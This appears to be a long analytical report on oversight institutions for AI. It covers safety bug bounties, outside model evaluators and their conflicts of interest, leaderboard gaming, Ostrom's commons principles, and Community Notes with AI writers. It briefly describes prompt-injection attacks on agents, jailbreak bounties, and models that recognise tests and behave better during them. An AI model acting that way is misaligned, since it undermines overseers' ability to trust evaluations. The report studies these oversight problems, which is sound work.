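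The strongest reason for vetting applies to biology bounties but not to curl, because a successful biology entry contains the kind of dangerous answer that the safeguards exist to prevent. If anyone could enter, someone who wanted to build a weapon could also claim to be a contestant, and the company could not easily tell the difference. If the company knows its testers by name, it can treat similar attempts by anyone else as hostile. In the inequality g < q × S, vetting and a signed agreement raise both q, the chance of catching someone who misuses a finding, and S, what that person would lose.

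Limited review time is a weaker reason, at least for a rich company. Curl could not hire more reviewers when reports multiplied, but OpenAI can, and its engineers also use its own models to reproduce flaws and test fixes. In November it raised its security rewards instead of ending them (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Clear, well-documented reports now earn a multiple of the basic reward, and researchers who keep contributing rise through five loyalty tiers with larger bonuses. These changes raise R mainly for careful people and give them a reason not to lose their accounts.

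### Low payouts and secrecy

OpenAI's public safety bounty looks much less generous. According to the forum post, it had paid six rewards in total, and the average over the latest three months was $250, the programme's minimum. Curl, which has no company behind it, used to pay at least $500. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI (2026) announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover most of a year or only a few months. They exclude anything OpenAI paid through its private biology contests or its larger security bounty.

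The post's author thinks the number was small most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Alternatively, few people may have heard of the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. A $250 reward could also put people off, since it justifies only one hour's work for a researcher who has a 20% chance of success and values their time at $50 an hour.

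The author also objects to OpenAI's rule for attacks in which hostile text on a web page or in a message takes control of a user's AI agent. OpenAI pays only if the attack works at least half the time. This makes claims quick to check, since five tries will reveal such an attack about 97% of the time. For an attack that works once in 100 tries, reviewers would need about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it. But if 100,000 users' agents read the same hostile page, an attack with a 1% success rate would still hit about 1,000 of them. OpenAI could pay for rarer failures when the reporter supplies a script that repeats the test automatically, which would shift most of the checking work to the reporter.

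Secrecy makes all of this hard for outsiders to judge. Curl aims to publish every report after dealing with it, including those it rejects, so a researcher who feels cheated can point to the record and others can check the maintainers' decisions. An AI company can't safely publish a working jailbreak or the answers it produced, but it could publish how many people applied, how many it accepted, how many reports it received and paid for, and why it rejected the rest. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a programme found few flaws because the safeguards were strong or because it admitted too few people to find them.

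The forum post suggests letting people without a track record prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, perhaps with an AI model grading their attempts. A company could set harmless questions there, tell its model to refuse them, and invite anyone who gets it to answer to the private programme. This would open the first stage to everyone without exposing dangerous answers. But a method that gets past the safeguards on harmless questions may also work on dangerous ones, and the person who finds it would not yet have signed any agreement.

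## Do AI evaluation norms survive when evaluation becomes an industry?

A working jailbreak is enough to show that a model's safeguards can fail. A finding that a model is safe is harder to trust, because it depends on who tested the model, what access they had, and whether the model had been trained on the test questions. When AI safety researchers began testing other people's models, they relied on personal contacts and good faith to settle these matters.

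### Four customs of a small field

Outside testers got access through people who knew one another. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testers examined GPT-4. They could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and they never had access to the version OpenAI released. OpenAI had no duty to give them access or to act on what they found. Two years later, the group of outside testers was still small. In answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside testers of its o3 model.

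Evaluators published their findings by agreement with the developer. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the organization had removed from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator that leaked would be easy to identify and could lose its access to every developer, so both q and S are high in the inequality g < q × S. The threat of losing access also discourages harsh criticism, because the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

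Test designers kept some questions private so that models could not memorise the answers. This works only if nobody who sees the questions also trains models. Epoch AI, a research group, kept the problems in its FrontierMath test secret, but OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in December 2024 or later. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

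Other designers published their questions with a marker, a sentence asking developers not to train on the file, followed by a long random code. Developers can search their training text for the code and delete any file that contains it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly seen a marked file. Like robots.txt, the marker depends on voluntary compliance. Even a careful developer may train on the questions, because someone who copies twenty of them into a blog post usually doesn't copy the marker. In 2023 OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public test with such a marker, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the test out of its published results.

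### Letting the public judge

Chatbot Arena, which students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped start in 2023, avoids leaks because its users constantly write new questions. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names.

The site turns these votes into ratings with a formula like the one chess players use:

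chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The software chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. It also adjusts for length and formatting, because voters tend to like long, neatly laid out answers.

Votes measure what people prefer, which is not always what is correct. By Condorcet's reasoning, more visitors won't help if most of them can't spot a subtle error in a medical answer. The votes are also open to Sybil attacks. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could usually recognise an unnamed model from its answers, and estimated that about a thousand votes could shift its rank. They worked with the site's operators on defences.

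The best-known criticism concerned the developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, analysed about two million contests and found that a few large companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. OpenAI and Google had also received about 20% and 19% of all the contest data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. A model the researchers trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of contests on a separate test built from similar questions, compared with 23.5% when trained without Arena data, but it did no better on a general knowledge test. Cohere had an interest in the result because it competes on the leaderboard, but the findings on private testing were still serious for a site that ranked companies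 by public vote.

The operators replied that any developer could test variants before release, that testing helped developers learn what users liked, and that the released model's score was based on new votes. They also disputed the study's figures for models with downloadable weights.

Fresh votes answer part of the criticism. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a typical random error of about 6 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies and kept the best score, that score would be about 13 points too high on average, and new votes would remove the excess. But the variants are not identical, and picking the one voters like best trains the company to please voters. The resulting gain in score remains after any number of fresh votes, as Goodhart's law predicts. With Llama 4, for example, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which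 took second place, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The operators then tightened their rules.

Arena, now a company, raised $100 million in 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Its customers include developers whose models it ranks. It says nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, and there is no good evidence that anyone has. But offending a developer could now cost it revenue, while the original project had little to lose.

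### From a final check to a desk in the building

Voters and outside testers usually see a model when it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. And a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stood to gain from its proposal to embed evaluators, but an outsider who sees only the finished model can't check the company's monitoring.

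Some AI companies had already widened evaluators' access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with a similar pledge. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month also calls for outside audits.

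Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, and Transluce and Goodfire, which specialise in examining how models behave and work internally.

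| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each Transluce employee |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What can the company remove? | Confidential information | Confidential information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
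| Can the company hold up a report? | It has no veto | It can ask for a delay |

OpenAI had signalled the last of these terms in September. Its principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers accept similar delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But it is hard to tell whether a company wants a delay to make repairs or to get past a product launch.

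OpenAI's version falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

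The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger gap than it looks, because harm inside the company was one of the main reasons for placing evaluators there. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's management will see them, but the public won't.

Apollo Research may also publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if its own staff can establish the information another way or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, welcomes the programme but calls it a retreat from Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks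 much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What readers are left with

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how these terms work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

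METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up, which is a sensible reason and arguably a safety reason, and it left METR free to publish its main conclusions. But readers can't retrace the argument and have to trust METR's judgement. METR's staff are again in the position of GPT-4's first testers, though with far better access and a formal right to say what is missing.

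Anthropic's August risk report shows why that right matters. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less sure, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without an outside reader of both versions, the public would not have known how close the judgment was.

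METR (2026) also published both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and explained how the two reviews differed.

### When must Anthropic call in a reviewer?

Anthropic's current scaling policy says the company will "work toward" regular outside review of its risk reports. It makes a review compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

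1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, the kind that can also trigger the policy's narrow pause. A model qualifies if, for example, Anthropic concludes that AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress.
2. The public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it does.

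The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They say whether they agree with the redactions and whether the missing material bears on any disagreement. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

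These terms are strong once a review starts. The weak point is the trigger, because Anthropic decides whether its own model meets the first condition. With an indicator of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, an honest company could reasonably conclude either way, and a company under pressure would have a reason to choose the answer that avoided a compulsory review. So far Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum by giving METR access without such a finding. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and any of them could object. Roughly once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

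### Too few auditors, or too few strangers?

The shortage looks manageable in terms of headcount. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If each of the six companies in the accord needed four such assessments a year, about 15 people working full-time could do them all. A permanent team of six in each company would require 36 people, out of a field of at least 1,100.

Independent evaluators are hard to find because a good evaluator has to know how frontier models work, and most people who know that have worked for a developer, own its shares or live among its staff. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, or with family, romantic or household ties to its employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's admission that "some METR staff have strong social ties to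 employees of AI companies" and notes that it shares a building with some of them. He also argues that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has, and that many of its staff would fail the legal independence test for accountants.

The friendships that let the field set up its evaluations quickly are now a reason to doubt those evaluations. That doesn't make METR's findings wrong. Its published estimate differed from Anthropic's public one, and it told readers how much it had to leave out. It also refuses payment, which few auditors in any industry do, and relies on donations instead. METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. A donor-funded group can be candid, but it can't easily grow to meet demand that a government has just created.

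Accenture, a consultancy with hundreds of thousands of employees, does evaluation work for Anthropic. Losing that work would barely affect its income, so it is less vulnerable to that threat than a small nonprofit. But in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's models, so a poor report on those models could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Several groups have proposed standards. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and recommends that evaluators test specific claims by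 the developer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready. Accountants check a company's books against known rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely state their safety claims in a form an auditor could disprove. On this view, more evidence should be public so that many people can debate it, and an official-looking audit in the meantime could reassure people more than it should.

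### The same conflict in finance

American law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, and the companies pay the auditors. In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo argued that large audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones, because a firm caught protecting one client could lose many others. Arthur Andersen was one of these large firms. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, together well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it broke up after Enron collapsed in 2001.

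DeAngelo treats a firm as one person. The partners who handled Enron gained a great deal from keeping it happy, while the damage from a scandal fell on some 85,000 colleagues. An evaluator with five or six possible clients has the opposite problem, because the whole organisation would lose a large part of its work if one developer left.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. Companies still pay their auditors, however. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so these figures overstate the general failure rate, but they show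 that reputation alone was not keeping audits sound.

The clearest test of who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors to half of the plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

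AI evaluators would find re-measuring the hardest part to copy. An inspector can check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney, but METR and Anthropic looked at the same private data and still disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed.

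## Which repairs worked, and could AI safety institutions use them?

The auditors in Gujarat reported pollution more honestly after researchers changed who chose and paid them. This change excluded nobody, whereas most repairs in the earlier histories excluded people or gave somebody new power.

| Repair | Case | What improved | Who lost out or gained power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted entry | Debian checks each new developer's identity | One person can't easily cast many votes | Users have no vote; current members choose future ones |
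| Graded permissions | Wikipedia makes new accounts wait before they can create articles or edit the most disputed ones | A vandal can do less damage with a new account | Honest newcomers wait too; experienced editors have more say |
| Automatic filters | ClueBot NG undoes vandalism on Wikipedia | Much crude vandalism disappears within seconds | Some honest beginners lose their edits; programmers decide what looks like vandalism |
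| Written constitution | Debian adopted one in 1998 | Members can recall their leader or overrule a decision | Developers gained power over the leader; users gained none |
| Proof of identity | Email providers check which domain sent a message | Forging a bank's address became harder | Mailing lists broke; Google and Yahoo now set terms for bulk senders |
| Paid staff | Companies began to fund OpenSSL after Heartbleed | The project had more money for upkeep | Companies that pay can influence which work comes first |
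| Law | California's SB 53 | Large AI developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, whatever they promised before | The state can sue; smaller developers are exempt, and large ones still write their own plans |

ClueBot NG has the clearest record in the table because researchers could count each undone edit. Nobody knows how many false votes Debian's checks prevented, and it is too early to say whether California's law has made any model safer. Deposits are not in the table because none of these communities properly tested one. Curl's founder rejected an entry fee, and Gitcoin charged a small one alongside other checks.

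Polymarket repaired its Bitcoin contract by averaging the price, which lowered the gain from cheating without keeping anyone out. This repair is better supported by evidence than most of the others. Rules that lower that gain are worth looking for before an institution restricts entry.

### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared forests, fishing grounds and irrigation canals. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users of an open resource would ruin it unless the state or private owners took control. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) replies that people have organised themselves to manage such resources for thousands of years. It defines a common-pool resource as one where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

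The time of the people who check encyclopedia articles fits this definition, because any stranger can use up an hour of a volunteer's time with a chatbot's irrelevant sources. The articles themselves don't fit, since reading one leaves just as much for the next reader. On Wikipedia, at curl and in many open-source projects, the shared resource that growth threatened was reviewers' time.

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she drew out eight principles, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises. The cases in this report met some of them:

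1. *Clear boundaries* around the resource and the people who may use it. Debian knows who its developers are. Usenet never knew who its users were.
2. *Rules that fit local conditions.* NoSleep limited everyone to one story a day because writers had begun posting series to collect votes. The White House promises of 2023 fitted Palantir poorly, since it had few valuable model weights to protect.
3. *A say in the rules* for the people who live under them. Debian's developers vote on theirs. Anyone can propose a Wikipedia policy, but by 2011 hardly anyone did.
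4. *Monitors* who are users themselves or answer to them. Volunteers patrol Wikipedia. Nobody had the job of checking the 2023 promises.
5. *Graduated sanctions*, which start small and grow with the offence. Wikipedia's editors usually warn people before blocking them. A spam blocklist can cut off a whole server at once, including its innocent users.
6. *Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.* Debian has its Technical Committee. Wikipedians who reverted newcomers with the tool Huggle rarely replied when the newcomers objected.
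7. *Freedom to organise* without interference from outside authorities. Reddit's staff sent NoSleep a crowd but let its moderators write the rules.
8. *Layers of organisation* in large systems, with small groups inside bigger ones. Reddit's groups have this. Bitcoin doesn't, so its whole network had to settle the dispute over block size together, and part of it left.

Debian meets nearly all eight principles and has lasted more than thirty years, while Usenet met few of them. But it is easy to find a principle that explains a known outcome. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) provides better evidence. It examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though those studies were about natural resources such as forests and fisheries.

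### Do village rules work among strangers?

Ostrom and colleagues accept that people who can identify one another are more likely than strangers to build the trust and reputations that sustain a norm. They hoped that the internet would let members of large groups monitor one another too. They also warn that when a group grows rapidly through migration, newcomers may not know the rules, and the original members may feel threatened and join the race to use up what is left of the shared resource.

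Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked how far the principles apply to worldwide resources and the risks of new technologies. Local commons have at most a few thousand users, who share a culture, live with the damage they cause and can learn from their mistakes within a lifetime, while global commons can have billions. With global commons, the people who gain most are often not the ones who lose, the damage is usually a by-product of something else, and there may be no second chance. Stern concluded that drawing boundaries makes little sense for a global resource but that most of the other principles still apply. He added four more: investing in science, combining scientific analysis with wide public discussion, planning for the rules to change, and using several kinds of institution.

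*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* takes the opposite view, that the problem has the same logic at both scales. It adds that a global arrangement which undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. Ostrom and colleagues give an example from Nepal, where the government replaced five irrigation systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees. The designers of the new system, Chiregad, concentrated on modern engineering and did not study the farmers' rules. Chiregad has never reliably supplied more than two of the villages that the old systems served.

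The most important of Stern's differences for online communities is probably who suffers the damage. A farmer who takes too much water must face the neighbours and may find the canal dry next year. Canter and Siegel, the lawyers who flooded Usenet with their green card advertisement, did not need Usenet for anything else. The principles therefore seem most useful for the regular members who do the upkeep, and much less useful for strangers who come once to take something.

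### A system built for hostile strangers

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a simple majority decided which notes appeared, the political side with more accounts would win. The software instead tries to work out why each person gave each rating:

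predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u is how generous rater u usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is apart from its politics. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from patterns in the ratings. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears only if i_n is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some smaller conditions.

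The software chooses the values that best predict the ratings, but it also penalises values far from zero, and the penalty on a note's helpfulness, i_n, is five times the penalty on viewpoints. Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous, and that the two political camps have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. Forty people from the 0.8 camp rate a note as helpful, which puts their ratings 0.7 above μ. The software can fit this gap by raising the note's helpfulness or by moving its viewpoint towards that camp's, and moving the viewpoint carries a smaller penalty. The best fit gives the note a viewpoint of about 0.63 and a helpfulness of only 0.16, which is too low for the note to be shown. A thousand such ratings would raise its helpfulness to just 0.17.

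Now suppose that the forty raters come equally from both camps and that each camp gives the note an average of 0.8. Viewpoint can't explain these high ratings, because it would push the two camps in opposite directions. The helpfulness score is the unexplained part of the average rating, 0.5, multiplied by k / (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. With forty ratings the score is 0.41 and the note appears. With ten it is 0.26 and the note doesn't appear yet, even though its average rating is the same.

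This design makes Sybil attacks harder without verifying anyone's identity, because false accounts that all favour one side have almost no effect. An attacker needs accounts that the software places in both camps. Laprevotte cites research showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement between the two sides, and simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing.

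The system also needs people who have visibly disagreed in the past. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out. One factor listed in Meta's *Community Notes PAO* was whether a country's users could produce the disagreement the algorithm requires.

### Do the notes help, and do they come in time?

A visible note slows a post's spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) matched posts that got a note with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found a 46.1% reduction.

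But most of the spreading happens before the note arrives. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median delay was 18 hours, while an average post got half the reposts of its first 36 hours in a little over six hours. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were therefore only 14.9% in their study and 11.6% in the other. If every note had appeared two hours after its post, the 14.9% would have been about 52%. These figures also cover only posts that got a note. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% ever got a visible note.

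X publishes about 9% of proposed notes and Meta 6%. Some of the rest are bad and should stay hidden, but many just need more raters. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes on X that met every condition for publication except having enough good ratings. A third of these had good enough ratings but too few. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

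One remedy is to require less evidence before publishing a note. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X had not, and recruited judges rated them about as good as the notes that only X had published. Relying on fewer ratings might make the system easier to manipulate, although Laprevotte's rule requires that a note still qualify after one extra hostile rating.

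### AI writers, human raters

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI programs that write Community Notes, and it controls them with several of the repairs in the table at once. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, describes how it works. A new program must first submit 50 test notes, and software checks that their links work, that they aren't abusive and that they address the post without giving opinions. The program then gets a daily quota that depends on its record. If its share of successful notes minus its share of rejected ones is 10%, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes for people to rate.

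The quota penalizes the programs' owners for wasting reviewers' time, which neither curl nor Wikipedia managed to do. X's own AI writer withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, but the withdrawn notes still count against its quota. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that appeared on X but received only 22% of all ratings. The total number of notes appearing each day was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier.

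Miller and colleagues assessed their own system, but outsiders can check much of this because X publishes the ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared up to March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Both took a median of about six hours to reach a verdict. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own program and found that 13.1% of its notes appeared, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts. But the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

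The raters also caught mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note based on the assumption that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and human raters kept it from appearing.

Still, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The most prolific belongs to the company that runs X and sets the quotas. That contributor is subject to the same rules as other AI writers, but the company can change them.

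### Fitting the repairs to commitments, bounties and evaluations

Proof of identity and vetted entry would do little for the voluntary commitments, since everyone knows who the twenty or so signatories are. Graduated sanctions would help more. The accord that six companies signed in September includes no penalty, and few would believe a threat as drastic as shutting a company down. Companies could instead put down deposits that they would lose for a breach. If skipping a safety test earned a company $100 million and auditors caught it half the time, a deposit of more than $200 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. The companies would also have to agree in writing on who judges a breach.

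The weakness of deposits is that companies would have to volunteer for them, and the careless ones wouldn't. Stern notes that a few large organisations do much of the damage to global resources, and many can escape the costs by moving to another country. He also cites the coal and oil companies that helped build opposition to climate science. AI developers are similarly rich and mobile, so deposits could supplement law but probably couldn't replace it.

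X's rules for AI writers suit ordinary bug bounties best. A new account could have one report open at a time and earn room for more as reviewers confirmed its findings. Software could reject any report whose test program failed to reproduce the flaw. Honest beginners would have to wait, but they wouldn't have to pay a fee. However, people whose quota depends on the share of their reports that are confirmed will look for easy flaws and avoid doubtful ones that might be serious. Counting a severe flaw as several minor ones would reduce this problem. Bounties for getting dangerous biological answers out of a model would still need to vet participants, for the reasons AI companies already give.

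In evaluations, the main problem is that each company chooses its own evaluators and controls what they may publish. Gujarat's method would address the choice of evaluators. The idea behind Community Notes might help with the limits on publication, because readers who can't see the evidence would have more reason to trust a conclusion that evaluators from opposing camps had both accepted. X's statistical method wouldn't work here, since it relies on more than a million raters. A simple rule would be enough, such as letting a safety claim stand only if it is accepted by both a reviewer the company proposes and a reviewer its critics propose.

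A rule that requires agreement between two sides favours whatever happens when they disagree. On X, the misleading post stays up without a note. If evaluators needed agreement before publishing a warning, the company's reviewer could block it. A company that needed agreement before releasing a model could be blocked every time by a critic who opposed all releases. Where the possible harm is permanent, blocked releases seem less dangerous than blocked warnings, but the critics' reviewer should have to name the evidence that would change their mind.

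### Three more differences from the older communities

Ostrom and colleagues recommend letting many groups try different rules at the same time. This makes it much less likely that every group fails, though each group is still as likely to make a mistake. Suppose ten villages each have an independent 5% chance of ruining their canal. The chance that all ten do so is about one in ten trillion, while the chance that at least one does is 40%. Villages can accept a 40% chance of at least one failure because the others survive and learn from it. But if a single AI developer's failure could harm everyone, that 40% is the risk that matters, and experimenting with ten sets of safety rules would be far less reassuring.

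Governments are also much more involved than Ostrom's seventh principle assumes. Ostrom and colleagues say that a state can help by supplying information and enforcing agreements that users reach themselves. But a government that buys a company's models, or wants its country to lead in AI, has its own reason to overlook a breach. Auditors who answered to several governments, or to a court, would be less exposed to this conflict of interest.

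AI agents weaken every repair that relies on time as proof of good faith. Wikipedia's 30-day wait, a reporter's quota and the rating history behind Community Notes all depend on a record taking more effort to build than most cheats will spend. One person's agents could now run a hundred accounts for a year, half of them posing as left-wing raters and half as right-wing ones. The false contributor Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust at XZ Utils, and agents could do the same at many projects at once. A record is much better evidence of good faith when someone has met the person it belongs to, as at Debian. Meeting people is slow, but the field of AI evaluation is small enough to make it practical.

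### The case against closing the door

Ostrom and colleagues point out that every method of exclusion must define who counts as a user, which determines who benefits. Latecomers may have to pay a high price or may never get in, and some rules exclude people who have looked after the resource for years.

Exclusion can also hide mistakes. In September 2022 X began tying the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after. The share of raters in the smaller political camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, its members' ratings moved towards the majority's, and controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. Raters seem to have started predicting the final result because their right to write notes depended on matching it.

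This is less certain because Twitter opened the notes to many more people that October, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of the month. The shifts were larger among people who had been rating before the change than among those who joined after it, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the earlier raters also had more reason to react to a new owner.

AI evaluation runs a similar risk, even without a formula. If developers invite back only the evaluators whose judgements they find reasonable, evaluators may adopt the developers' idea of what is reasonable. A shared mistake would then look like expert consensus. The people left out include those who would bear much of the harm, such as workers whose employers adopt a faulty system and people in countries without a frontier developer. Few of them could judge a test of a model's hacking ability, but they may know things the testers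 don't, such as how a hospital uses the software or which failures would be irreversible.

Much of this exclusion is unnecessary. A working jailbreak has to stay secret, but the list of risks that testers look for mostly doesn't. An evaluator could publish that list in advance and let anyone suggest additions. Reviewers would have to read the suggestions, and AI agents could send thousands, so even this limited public input would need a filter and a quota.
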